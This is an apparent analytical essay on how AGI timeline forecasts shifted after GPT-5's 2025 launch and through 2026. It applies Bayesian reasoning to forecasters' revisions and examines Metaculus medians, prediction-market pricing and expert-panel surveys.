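Gary Marcus, in *GPT-5 hot take*, acknowledged good progress on many fronts but wrote that almost three years and many billions of dollars had produced a model that was "still part of the pack". He added that the problems he had said GPT-5 wouldn't solve were still there. He was right that there would be no giant leap, and people who had predicted one should give him credit. But Marcus, a sceptic, and Wildeford, who believes in steady progress, both expected an ordinary launch, so it can't show which of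 them is right about AGI, whereas a result well below the trend would have supported Marcus.

Some sceptics didn't dispute the trend. Commenting on Zvi's *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025), the LessWrong user Thane Ruthenis called rapid progress "indisputable" but was surer than ever that large language models would not scale to AGI. He put the chance that they would transform the world or cause a catastrophe at about 20%. This objection is hard to answer with benchmarks, because if time horizons measure the wrong abilities, they can double on schedule for years without AGI getting any closer.

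Some readers, unlike most, moved toward shorter timelines. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of the Redwood Research post in which Greenblatt lengthened his timeline had shortened theirs, because they thought OpenAI's modest release would encourage rivals such as xAI and Meta to try for the lead and bring in more money. Another cited a report that GPT-5 was notably better than its rivals at hacking, and now took more seriously the idea that language models might be enough for AGI.

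### How strong Greenblatt's evidence was

Bayes' rule gives a way to check whether a forecaster has moved too far. In its odds form, with H as the hypothesis and E as the evidence, it is

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

The left side is the odds on H after seeing the evidence, and the first term on the right is the odds before. The last term is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if H is true divided by its probability if H is false. If the ratio is 1, the evidence does not change the odds.

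For Greenblatt, H can be the full automation of AI research by the start of 2029. He gave this 25% in January 2025, which is odds of 1 to 3, or 0.33. In August he gave it 15%, which is 15 to 85, or 0.18. Dividing the second by the first gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.53. For full automation by the start of 2033, he went from 50% to 45%, so the ratio is 0.82. (This second figure is less certain, because Greenblatt later gave an earlier date for his January median. If he was above 50% in January, then the ratio was lower.)

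A ratio of 0.53 means that Greenblatt considered what he saw in 2025 about half as likely if AI research would be automated by 2029 as if it would not. For example, he would get this ratio by giving a year without a big jump a 40% chance in the first case and a 75% chance in the second. This is a moderate judgment, because it allows that such a year could still come before early automation.

His two forecasts also divide the future into three periods.

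| Full automation of AI research | January 2025 | August 2025 | New probability divided by old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 25% | 15% | 0.6 |
| 2029 to 2032 | 25% | 30% | 1.2 |
| 2033 or later, or never | 50% | 55% | 1.1 |

Greenblatt lowered his probability for the earliest period by ten percentage points and raised it for the next four years by five. The last column shows how well each period fits the evidence, and the middle period fits best. His revision follows the same pattern as the invented example. He had mostly lost confidence in a very fast route to automation.

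A reader who suspected Greenblatt of over-updating on GPT-5 suggested that OpenAI might have wanted the smallest model that could match its competitors, perhaps to put pressure on Anthropic's prices or to avoid alarming the public. Greenblatt replied on Redwood Research's blog that his update "isn't mostly from GPT-5", and that the release had only prompted him to write up his views on 2025. He conceded that a title about 2025 "as of GPT-5" might have been more accurate.

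His post supports this view. The pace he reported for 2025 included o3, and the fast year he had imagined would have shown up on more than one measure. He had expected an eight-hour time horizon, a near-maximum score on SWE-bench Verified, and perhaps 75% to 80% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI's pricing strategy can't explain why no other company produced a jump that size.

The reply also limits how much GPT-5 can have mattered, because "not mostly" means the launch provided less than half of his evidence. If it had provided exactly half, its likelihood ratio would have been about 0.73, since 0.73 × 0.73 is about 0.53. That would have lowered his probability of early automation from 25% to just under 20%, so GPT-5 by itself can have lowered it by five or six points at most.

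One part of Greenblatt's case looks weaker in hindsight. He counted GPT-5 among several training runs "much bigger than GPT-4" that had brought no very large jump. A month later, Epoch AI estimated that most leading models since GPT-4 had used less than three times as much training compute as GPT-4. If Epoch is right, companies had tested larger training runs less thoroughly that year than he thought. His other evidence, the time horizons, doesn't depend on how companies trained their models, but it depends heavily on METR. Another commenter on LessWrong warned against giving too much weight to a single data set, however good. This seems a better objection to Greenblatt's update than the one about a single model.

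### Why expected updates must average zero

Before seeing any evidence, a forecaster should expect the coming changes in their probability to cancel out on average. This follows from a basic identity:

P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E)

A forecaster's probability today is a weighted average of the probabilities they might hold tomorrow. If one result would lower it, some other result must raise it. A forecaster who expects to be less confident next month whatever happens should be less confident now.

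A forecast can change by different amounts after an ordinary year and an extraordinary one. Suppose a forecaster gives early automation a 25% chance and would lower this to 15% after an ordinary year. If they think an ordinary year has a 70% chance, then an extraordinary one must raise the probability to 48%, because 0.7 × 15% + 0.3 × 48% is about 25%. The more confidently they expect an ordinary year, the more an extraordinary one must raise their forecast. If they are about 88% confident, it must rise to 100%, and with any more confidence their probabilities are inconsistent. Greenblatt's drop from 25% to 15% was therefore reasonable only if he had seen at least about a 12% chance of some other kind of year. He had, since he wrote that unusually fast progress had seemed "pretty plausible".

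Someone who was 90% sure of an ordinary launch should have revised their forecast much less when it came. Suppose a spectacular launch would have doubled their probability of early automation from 25% to 50%. An ordinary one should then lower it only to 22%. This is the main reason Wildeford and Greenblatt could read the same launch differently without either making a mistake. Wildeford got roughly what he had predicted, while Greenblatt had given a substantial probability to something that didn't happen. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* says that it was drafted before the launch and that nothing in it needed changing afterwards.

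The rule applies to the probability of a fixed event, such as automation by 2029, but not to medians, which move later as years pass without AGI.

Forecasters who lengthened their timelines because of a weak launch should also have been ready to shorten them after a strong one. Greenblatt did so in April 2026, raising his probability for the end of 2028 from 15% to 26% after the new coding models surprised him. That implies a likelihood ratio of 2.0, which almost exactly cancels the ratio of 0.53 from the year before.

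Some people who cited GPT-5 would probably have held the same view after an impressive launch. Two days after the release, David Sacks, who led AI policy in the Trump administration, wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong" and that AGI was overhyped, as Obsolete reported. Zvi pointed out that Sacks had been making similar claims since he joined the administration, and called GPT-5 merely the latest talking point. If Sacks would have said the same after a better launch, his view was not evidence about GPT-5. The same goes for any enthusiast who would have expected AGI soon no matter what OpenAI released.

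### The same objection in November 2026

Fifteen months later, the AI Futures Project's forecasters moved their dates much further than Greenblatt had, this time to earlier ones. In a passage Zvi quotes, Lifland and his colleagues called METR's report on Anthropic the "single biggest source" of the change, though not the only one. Anyone who thought people overreacted to GPT-5 should ask whether these forecasters overreacted too.

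Part of the 2025 argument doesn't apply to METR's estimate. GPT-5 was a product, and OpenAI's choices about price and speed affected how impressive it looked. METR was estimating how much AI sped up AI research, which is close to what the forecasters were trying to predict. But the report covered one company, and its estimate is harder to check than a model that anyone can use.

The zero-average rule allows a large change in a forecast if the evidence is surprising enough. Suppose a forecaster thought there was a 30% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027, and a 4% chance of a report like METR's, close to the probability the project's model had implied for such a large speed-up. They could move to 60% on seeing the report, provided they would have dropped to just under 29% without it, a change small enough to go unnoticed. But if they had thought the report had a 50% chance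 of appearing, moving to 60% on seeing it would require them to drop to zero without it.

The complaint that people should have updated months earlier has merit here. Zvi asked what they had expected METR to find inside Anthropic, given what the company had already disclosed. If they expected roughly what METR found, they had little reason to update on the report.

Very surprising evidence may also be wrong. Suppose that a speed-up as large as METR's estimate had a 4% chance of being real, and that METR would report one 80% of the time if it was real and 10% of the time if it wasn't. A report would then raise the probability that the speed-up is real to only 25%, because false reports would outnumber true ones three to one. These error rates are invented, and the forecasters had other reasons to trust the result. But the version of their model that produced the earliest date kept only the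 futures that matched METR's figure, so it left out the chance that the figure was mistaken. METR's plausible range for the speed-up from all causes together went as low as 1.3 times the historical rate of progress, which would be much less surprising.

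## Prediction platforms around the GPT-5 launch

Prediction platforms keep a running forecast, so they are better than Greenblatt's and Wildeford's occasional posts for tracking how opinion changed in the days around GPT-5's launch on 7 August 2025. On Metaculus, the median date for a weak form of AGI moved 13 days earlier between three weeks before the launch and three weeks after it. It moved later during the autumn, but the passing of time may account for that. The median date for a stronger form moved 11 months later between August and November, which is probably more than the passing of time alone would explain.

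### What the platforms collect

On Metaculus, forecasters spread their probability over the possible dates, and the site publishes a community median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Forecasters compete for accuracy scores and don't bet money.

Manifold, Polymarket and Kalshi are markets where people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum, such as $1, if an event happens by a deadline. A $1 contract priced at 15 cents implies a probability of about 15%, because anyone who thought the event much more likely could expect to profit by buying. Manifold uses a play currency called mana, while Polymarket and Kalshi use real money. Real money gives traders a stronger reason to correct a bad price, but also a reason to avoid bets that won't pay for years.

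Forecasters on all four platforms choose whether to take part. Unlike a structured expert panel, they therefore don't represent a defined group, and the people behind each platform's forecast change from month to month.

### What would count as AGI

The platforms settle each question according to written conditions called resolution criteria, which range from an AI playing an old video game to a company's own announcement.

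*When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) is the easier of the two main Metaculus questions. To qualify, a system must hold a text conversation well enough to win the silver Loebner Prize, from an old competition for programs that imitate people. It must score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader can work out what a pronoun refers to. It must beat about three-quarters of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages. It must also learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play. A single system must do all of this, and it must be unified enough to explain its answers or describe the game as it plays.

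AI companies have little commercial reason to put one system through these tests, so the question could stay open long after such a system is possible. One trader in Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025*, which referred to the Metaculus question, bet against it because of the game and the "unified system" requirement. When that market opened, the Metaculus median was 18 October 2025. The Metaculus question was still open a year after that date.

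Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) sets stricter requirements. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* reproduces its requirement of a two-hour Turing test, in which the judges can exchange text, images and audio with the system as they try to identify it as a machine. The system must also be able to control a robot that assembles a detailed model of a Ferrari racing car from written instructions. Ånestrand's *Forecasting AGI* (2025) describes the last two requirements, both exams, in full. The system must average 90% on MMLU, the general knowledge test, with at least 75% in every subject, and solve 90% of the programming problems in the APPS set at the first attempt.

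The Metaculus dates are not directly comparable with Kokotajlo's or Lifland's. An AI could automate all AI research and still fail Metaculus's tests because it couldn't build the car. It could also pass all four tests and, as Ånestrand warned, be too poor at acting on its own to replace human workers. TED-AI requires no robotics, but it requires far more mental ability than passing MMLU does.

Any Manifold user can create a market, so the site has many on AGI, with different criteria. Longterm Wiki's *AGI Timelines Dashboard* relies on "AGI When?", which requires a high-quality Turing test. Another series has a market for each year, including *Will we get AGI before 2032*, and requires a publicly announced system that could perform any intellectual task a person can. Manifold's *By which years will AGI be released* uses a definition by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, who compare AI with a well-educated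 adult in ten areas of thinking. A system must score above 95%, while GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 58%.

The dashboard also follows a Kalshi contract on whether AI will pass a Turing test before 2030. But the AGI contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket that The Information reported on pay out if OpenAI announces that it has developed AGI, without requiring an AI to pass any test.

### Metaculus medians in 2025 and 2026

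Most of the readings below come from Metaculus itself. Ånestrand recorded the February 2025 reading, Wiblin quoted the January 2026 one, and Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* and related pages record those for February and March 2026. A dash means no reading is on record for that date.

| Date of reading | Weakly general AI | First general AI |
|---|---|---|
| 4 February 2025 | – | Mid-2030 |
| 18 July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | – |
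| 9 August 2025 | – | July 2032 |
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | – |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| 4 November 2025 | 10 November 2027 | June 2033 |
| 29 January 2026 | – | November 2033 |
| 26 February 2026 | – | April 2033 |
| 15 March 2026 | – | September 2032 |
| 20 March 2026 | 11 April 2028 | August 2032 |
| 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | October 2032 |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

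Forecasts on the weak question barely changed between the readings before and after the launch. The median moved 13 days earlier, from 2 May to 19 April 2027, while the date by which forecasters gave a 25% chance moved 12 days later and the 75% date moved 27 days later. By 31 August, Metaculus had 1,674 forecasters on the question, only 11 more than in July. Commentators had been calling GPT-5 a failure for three weeks by then, so a sudden loss of confidence should have been visible, unless most forecasters hadn't yet revisited the question.

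There is no securely dated reading of the general question from just before the launch. On 9 August, two days after it, the median was two years later than in February, but forecasters may have made that change over six months or partly in those two days. Another reading, of July 2033, appeared beside an older Metaculus question from 2020, but its date is uncertain. If it is from June 2025, as it may be, the median was a year earlier just after the launch than before it. This is too little evidence to claim that the launch moved the general question's median in either direction.

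Wiblin gave a different starting point, putting the median at July 2031 at the start of 2025. He put it at November 2033 a year later, and thought this change of more than two years fairly reflected the mood in the AI industry. Ånestrand's starting figure is about a year earlier than Wiblin's and probably more reliable, because he wrote it down at the time, along with a range from December 2026 to March 2039 for the middle half of the forecast. With his starting point, the median moved more than three years later in twelve months.

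### How far a median moves when nothing happens

Some of these changes would have occurred even if nobody had changed their mind about AI. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has the same chance of arriving every day. The probability that it still hasn't arrived after t days is

S(t) = e^(−λt)

where λ is the daily rate. The median is m days away, where S(m) = 1/2, so m = ln 2 / λ. Now suppose s days pass without AGI. The probability of waiting at least another m days is

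S(s + m) / S(s) = e^(−λm) = 1/2

If the chance of AGI stays constant, the median date moves one day later for each day without AGI. On 4 November 2025, for example, the weak median was 736 days away, which corresponds to a constant chance of about 29% a year. A forecaster who kept that estimate for the next year would have moved the median from November 2027 to November 2028 without becoming any more pessimistic.

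The next table compares the weak median with this rule.

| Period | Days passed | Change in median | Change beyond one day per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July to 31 August 2025 | 44 | 13 days earlier | 57 days earlier |
| 31 August to 4 November 2025 | 65 | 205 days later | 140 days later |
| 4 November 2025 to 26 July 2026 | 264 | 287 days later | 23 days later |
| 26 July to 26 October 2026 | 92 | 355 days earlier | 447 days earlier |

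Between November 2025 and July 2026, the median forecast date for AGI moved more than nine months later, but almost all of that shift matched the time that had passed. Forecasters thought AGI was about as far away in July as they had in November, so it would have been misleading to report a nine-month delay. The March median fits the same pattern.

The autumn of 2025 looks different, because the median moved 140 days further than the rule predicts. However, Metaculus forecasters didn't believe in a constant chance. They gave weakly general AI a higher chance per day in the near future than later on, and a median moves faster when that is so. If f is the probability per day, the general rule is

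days moved per day = f(today) / (2 × f(median))

If AGI has the same chance of arriving each day, given that it hasn't arrived already, the probability density f at the median date is half of what it is today, so the median moves one day later for each day that passes without AGI. If f is the same on both dates, the median moves only half a day. If the probability is concentrated in the near future, the median can move several days.

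On 31 August, forecasters gave weakly general AI a 25% chance of arriving by 9 January 2026, 131 days away. The next 25% covered 465 days, and the 25% after that covered 1,143. If each portion were spread evenly, the 65 days that had passed by 4 November would remove 12.4 percentage points. The new median would be the date by which half of the remaining 87.6 points had accumulated, which is 6.2 points beyond the old median. At the third portion's rate, this would move the median 284 days later. An even spread somewhat exaggerates the effect, because the chance would decline gradually and so be higher just after the old median. But the median actually moved only 205 days, so the passage of time alone could account for most or all of the change.

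*Forecasting AGI* gives a reason to expect the chance to fall. Ånestrand thought it made sense that the Manifold forecasts of that time rose quickly at first and more slowly after 2029. If AGI hadn't arrived by then, it might be harder to build than people expected, and governments would have had more time to agree on regulation or even a pause.

The calculation assumes that forecasters revise promptly, and many evidently don't. Applied to the July forecast, it predicts that the median would move about 150 days later by the end of August, but the median moved 13 days earlier. Some of the autumn's change may have come from late revisions. From 18 July to 4 November, the median moved 192 days later. The calculation predicts a shift of 109 days with a constant chance and up to about 370 with the uneven one, so the weak question gives no clear sign that forecasters became more pessimistic after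 GPT-5.

The general question gives some sign of this. Its median moved 11 months later in the 87 days after 9 August. Some of that shift would be expected just because time passed without AGI arriving: three months if the chance of arrival is constant over time, or about six given the uneven spread of the August forecast. That leaves between five and eight months of actual lengthening. The 25% date moved about ten and a half months later, and the 75% date moved three and a half years later, from December 2041 to June 2045. Kokotajlo and Lifland also lengthened their timelines that autumn, and Karpathy gave his ten-year estimate, so the launch is only one of several possible causes.

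Small movements in either question mean very little. Between 30 October and 4 November 2025, the median date for weakly general AI moved 24 days later. On a related Metaculus question, the expected gap between weakly general AI and superintelligence grew from 32.8 months in October to 36.4 months five days later. Both figures came from 332 forecasters, so the increase of almost four months was probably caused by a few people revising their answers.

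Metaculus also lets users vote on which factors would bring AGI sooner or later, but the votes don't help explain the revisions. In March 2026, the factors listed on the general question included AI companies losing their funding when a bubble burst, and strong US government regulation. Users had marked both as making AGI come earlier, perhaps because they had misread the labels.

### Shorter dates in 2026

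The general median began shifting to earlier dates in February 2026, before Kokotajlo, Lifland and Greenblatt published their shorter timelines in April. It went from November 2033 in late January to August 2032 on 20 March, according to Longterm Wiki. The passage of time alone would have pushed it later, so some forecasters must have changed their minds or new ones must have joined. The median then hardly moved until the end of July.

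By 26 October, the Metaculus forecast for AGI was 8 November 2030, almost two years earlier than in July and within a few months of the date Ånestrand had found in February 2025. Metaculus forecasters had therefore reversed the 2025 shift toward later dates before the AI Futures Project published its November update. The middle half of the forecast had also narrowed, from fourteen years in August 2025 to about eight and a half years, from March 2028 to October 2036.

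The median on the weak question moved almost a year earlier over the same three months, to 3 September 2027, but forecasters gave a 25% chance to dates up to 23 September 2026, which had already passed. Some of them may have believed that an existing system met the criteria and that Metaculus would settle the question with an earlier date. Others may have left old forecasts in place. If all of that 25% was out of date, removing it would move the median later, possibly to as late as October 2028. The July median may have had the same problem, so the general question is better evidence of a change of opinion.

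Metaculus forecasts have jumped by years before, and forecasters didn't expect it. In the older question with the uncertain July 2033 figure, participants predicted what AGI date the site's top forecasters would give on 1 July 2022. The 81 participants had a median of May 2035 and gave only a 25% chance to anything earlier than May 2031. The answer was June 2030. Predictions closed in late April 2022, so the median was off by nearly five years on a forecast just over two months ahead.

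### What moved on launch day

In August 2025, traders could bet in several prediction markets that had GPT-5 in the title or depended on it, but most were not about the arrival of AGI.

The simplest contracts concerned the release date. Struct's *Will GPT-5 be released on August 10* gives the rules for one, which required public access and excluded closed tests. A few days before the launch, Polymarket gave a 75% chance of release by 10 August, according to Digital Moneybox's *Betting Markets Suggest Open AI Will Release GPT-5 This Week*. Some people suspected that large purchases from new accounts came from insiders. On Metaculus' *When will GPT-5 be available to the general public* (2024), the median was 12 August, five days after the actual release. When OpenAI released the model, each contract settled at full value or zero, and the size of the price change depended only on how uncertain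 traders had been about the date.

Another group of questions was about whether OpenAI would call GPT-5 AGI, which it didn't. Fortune's *GPT-5 is finally here* (2025) reported that Altman called the model a "significant step" along the path to AGI. Manifold's *Will OpenAI say GPT-5 is AGI* closed with the answer "no" the next day, after only 16 people had traded on it. The median forecast on Metaculus' *Will OpenAI claim GPT-5 is AGI within 30 days after its release* was 1%, so the lack of such a claim was no reason to revise an AGI timeline.

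Contracts on which company has the top-ranked model are easier to mistake for evidence about AGI, because traders' opinions of GPT-5 affected their prices directly. Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of August* used the ranking on LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The company with the highest text score at noon, New York time, on 31 August would win. The rules specified the ranking without "style control", an adjustment for formatting and length. Ties were broken alphabetically, so Google would beat OpenAI.

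A fall in OpenAI's price on such a contract would mean traders expected another company's model to win more votes that month. GPT-5 could have been an enormous advance and still lost to Google by one point, and if AI progress had stopped, OpenAI might have won with a very small improvement. The contract compared companies' models with each other, whereas an AGI timeline depends on how quickly the leading models advance, whichever company makes them.

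There is no record of an AGI-date contract on Polymarket or Kalshi moving on launch day. The prices in The Information date from about the end of 2025, months after the launch. A Manifold user had set up a market on whether GPT-5 would make very near-term AGI seem more likely, based on a comparison with prices from the midnight before the launch. The user planned to settle it at an undisclosed time about a month later, because anyone could distort the result by placing a large bet at the right moment.

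Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which copies the criteria of the Metaculus question, had an expected year of 2036.04 in April 2025. In December, it had the same expected year and the same 23 traders. Probably nobody had traded in between, so the unchanged forecast doesn't show that the traders had considered GPT-5 and found it unsurprising.

### Why prices for distant dates mislead

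With so few traders, a price can be wrong for months, and one person can change it. On Manifold's *Will OpenAI claim that it has achieved AGI in 2025*, one 500-mana bet lowered the probability from 23% to 15%. Anyone who noticed the drop might have looked for news to explain it.

Manifold's AGI forecasts also differed from each other. In April 2025, its yearly markets put the chance of AGI at 32% before 2028 and 56% before 2029, which implies a median during 2028. Manifold's forecast page gave a forecast of AGI by 2030, and its copy of the Metaculus question gave 2036. The forecasts differ partly because only the copied question requires a robot. The 2036 figure is also an average, and allowing for dates as late as 2100 pulls it later than a median.

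The Information reported that Manifold traders thought AGI was equally likely to come before or after 2036. That year matches the average in the copied question, so The Information may have mistaken an average based on the opinions of 23 people for a median.

Two prices in the yearly series were inconsistent. AGI before 2032 was priced at 69% and AGI before 2033 at 68%, although any AGI that meets the first deadline also meets the second. A trader could have bought "yes" on 2033 for 68 mana and "no" on 2032 for 31, and been sure of getting back at least 100. But this guaranteed a profit of only one mana on 99, possibly not until the end of 2031, and the trader could probably have found a better use for the mana within a week.

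Waiting has a larger effect when the money is real. Suppose a trader thinks an event has probability p, could earn interest at a rate r elsewhere, and has to wait T years for a contract to pay $1. Buying "yes" is worthwhile only if its price is below

p / (1 + r)^T

and buying "no" is worthwhile only if the price of "yes" is above

1 − (1 − p) / (1 + r)^T

If p is 30%, r is 4% and T is five years, these limits are 25 cents and 42 cents. A trader who is confident that the probability is 30% has no reason to correct a price between them. Even if everyone thought the event was impossible, its price could stay as high as 18 cents. For a one-year contract, that maximum is only 4 cents, and the problem disappears if the platform pays enough interest on money in open bets. It affects distant dates most, which forecasters need to find a median in the 2030s.

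Winning a bet on AGI, unlike one on an election, is worth little to a trader who expects AGI to end in catastrophe or to make everyone so rich that a few thousand dollars no longer matter. This lowers what these traders will pay for "yes", which pushes the price in the opposite direction from the interest rate.

The wording of the Kalshi and Polymarket contracts causes an even bigger problem, because a company can announce AGI without having it, or have it without announcing it. The probability of an announcement is

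P(announcement) = P(AGI) × P(announcement | AGI) + P(no AGI) × P(announcement | no AGI)

The Information found that traders on the two exchanges put the chance of OpenAI announcing AGI in the coming year at 11% to 15%. Suppose, for illustration, that traders gave OpenAI a 5% chance of having AGI that year, a 60% chance of announcing it if it did, and a 10% chance of announcing it if it didn't. The price would be 12.5%, and 9.5 points of that would come from the chance of an announcement without AGI. Traders with very different views about AGI could arrive at the same price. A price change could also reflect a new opinion about OpenAI's publicity or its contracts. One Manifold trader argued that OpenAI reportedly needed $100 billion in profits before it could declare AGI, and another replied that OpenAI only had to claim it had AGI.

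Looser wording makes a market's price even harder to interpret. In July 2025, traders on Manifold's *Will OpenAI hint at or claim to have AGI* put the chance of either happening by the end of the year at 19%. The market had plenty of traders, about 1,800, but they had to consider whether an OpenAI employee's joke on social media might count as a hint. That October, Metaculus forecasters gave a 1% chance that any major AI company would claim in 2025 to have developed AGI.

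## Surveys of experts and forecasters

The median forecast on Metaculus can move without anyone changing their mind, because the group of forecasters changes over time. Surveying the same people again avoids this problem. The Forecasting Research Institute questioned a panel of AI experts in mid-2025 and again in spring 2026. On average, they expected AI to have a larger effect by 2040 in the second survey than in the first. But the institute reported no earlier AGI dates to compare with those it collected in 2026, so the surveys can't show whether the experts moved their dates as Kokotajlo and Lifland did.

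### The LEAP panel

Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) as a three-year project. Its experts are AI scientists, people from the AI industry, economists and policy researchers. The early rounds included 68 economists and 119 people working on AI policy. The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters, who predicted world events unusually well in past tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the public.

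Most rounds of the Forecasting Research Institute's survey cover a new topic, such as robotics or AI research. The first question repeated from the opening round was about AI's effect on society by 2040. Panelists answered it in the summer of 2025, around or before GPT-5's launch, and again between 20 April and 11 May 2026. They divided 100% probability among the levels of a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7, a "technology of the decade", electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9, and the rise of humans at level 10. Each panelist's average is the sum of the levels multiplied by their probabilities. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares these averages for people who answered both times, 264 of whom were experts or superforecasters.

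| Group | Mid-2025 | April–May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

These changes are small. About 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% rose and 11% fell by more than a level. If those percentages refer to the 264, about 40 people made a large move up and 29 a large move down. A gap at least that wide would occur nearly a quarter of the time if each of them were equally likely to move either way. The change in which level people thought most likely is clearer. The share of experts who chose level 8 rose from 38% to 53%, and the superforecasters' most common choice went from level 7 to level 8.

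These results are hard to reconcile with a general loss of confidence in AI that lasted into 2026, but they don't rule out a temporary one. The Metaculus median for the stronger form of AGI moved to a later date in the autumn and started to move back in February. The panel's forecasts could have done the same in the nine months between surveys without either survey showing it. The question was also poorly suited to detecting the kind of revision that Kokotajlo made. Someone who moves their AGI forecast from 2028 to 2030 still expects AGI to have ten years to change the world by 2040, and so has little reason to lower their forecast on this question.

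Going back to the same people matters because experts disagree so much. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, split the variation in the experts' forecasts into two parts. The usual formula for this, where X is the quantity forecast and i is the expert, is

Var(X) = E[Var(X | i)] + Var(E[X | i])

The first term on the right measures how uncertain a typical expert is, and the second measures how far apart the experts' central estimates are. Each accounted for roughly half of the total. With that much disagreement, a change in the panel's membership can shift the average even if nobody changes their forecast. Suppose 50 panelists expect AGI in 2035 and 50 expect it in 2055, so the average is 2045. If ten of the second group drop out, the average falls to about 2044. The institute's matched comparison avoids this problem, but it omits the current views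 of people who dropped out.

### The panel's AGI dates

In the 2026 round, the experts' median date for AGI was 2050, and the superforecasters' was 2047. Both dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median member of each group thought 80% likely. On the same condition, the experts gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying the experts' probabilities by 0.8 removes the condition and gives a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. This puts the date by which AGI is 50% likely at around 2057, a rough figure because it combines medians that may come from different people.

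The institute's definition is demanding too. A commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the occupation's useful tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. More than half of the panel must also agree that such a system exists. These conditions would therefore be met later than the day an AI company first has AGI in-house.

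Still, the definition probably explains only a small part of the gap between the panel's forecasts and those of Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027. In April 2026, Kokotajlo expected TED-AI around mid-2029 and Lifland around mid-2033, even though TED-AI has to beat top experts, a higher standard than the 90th percentile. Most of the panel evidently expected much slower progress. Murphy and colleagues had already found in 2025 that the great majority of LEAP forecasts fell far short of the warnings from the heads of AI companies.

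An earlier LEAP question described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would later pick each as the best match. Critics, including titotal, objected that the Forecasting Research Institute had misreported the answers as the chances of each scenario. A panelist could be certain that progress would be moderate and still answer 30% for rapid progress, because they expected 30% of their colleagues to pick it. The institute changed its wording. The AGI question avoids this problem because it asks for the probability that a majority of the panel will agree that AGI has arrived. But panelists who think their colleagues will be slow to admit this should give later dates.

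Another of the panel's forecasts casts some doubt on how carefully the experts had thought about the longer term. METR's 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours when the round opened. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which implies a doubling about every seven months, the same as METR's original estimate of the trend. But the experts' median date for reaching eight hours was 2030. Going from 3.4 hours to 8 takes only 1.2 doublings, so the two answers imply that the doubling time would lengthen to between two and three years. The superforecasters expected eight hours in 2028, which implies a milder slowdown.

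The experts may have had a reason to expect progress to slow so sharply after 2026, but it seems at least as likely that they extended the trend for the near date and relied on general caution for the far one. AI soon outpaced their forecasts. On 8 May, before the round closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to its chart, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes.

### What forecasters expected of 2025

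If AI had fallen behind expectations in 2025, forecasts made before the year began should look too high. AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, collected such forecasts between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) published the answers of 421 people in *AI 2025 Forecasts* in May. After the year ended, Epoch AI scored the forecasts in an analysis written with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

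The respondents were volunteers, and most came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Nearly three-quarters reported some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a threshold called high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Three-quarters gave HLMI more than a 10% chance of leading to something as bad as human extinction. Their views were therefore much closer to those of the AI safety community than to those of AI researchers in general, and one might have expected them to overestimate progress.

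In five questions, respondents predicted the best score AI would reach on a benchmark by the end of 2025. The last column of the table shows the actual gain divided by the median predicted gain.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Actual gain / forecast gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.06 |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.78 |
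| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.74 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.35 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.02 |

Respondents were too optimistic only about SWE-bench Verified. Some had based their forecasts on a score of 72% for OpenAI's o3, but Binksmith and colleagues later decided not to count that score because o3 had been allowed five attempts at each problem. The forecast of 88% was also very ambitious, since all the models Epoch AI had tested on the benchmark had together solved 87% of the problems.

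Respondents underestimated the Cybench score by 20 points. Part of the error came from the organisers, who gave 35% as the best existing score when a US government institute had already measured 45% for o1. But even from the correct starting score, the 27-point gain that respondents expected would have given 72%, still ten points too low. Several respondents had thought AI companies would avoid reporting high scores because skill at hacking would bring them more scrutiny.

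The OSWorld result is less reliable than it looks because the benchmark's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the forecast and the result don't refer to quite the same test. The RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven tasks, and nobody had tested some of the newest models, so the true figure may be higher. For comparison, an expert at the 90th percentile scored 1.22 in eight hours.

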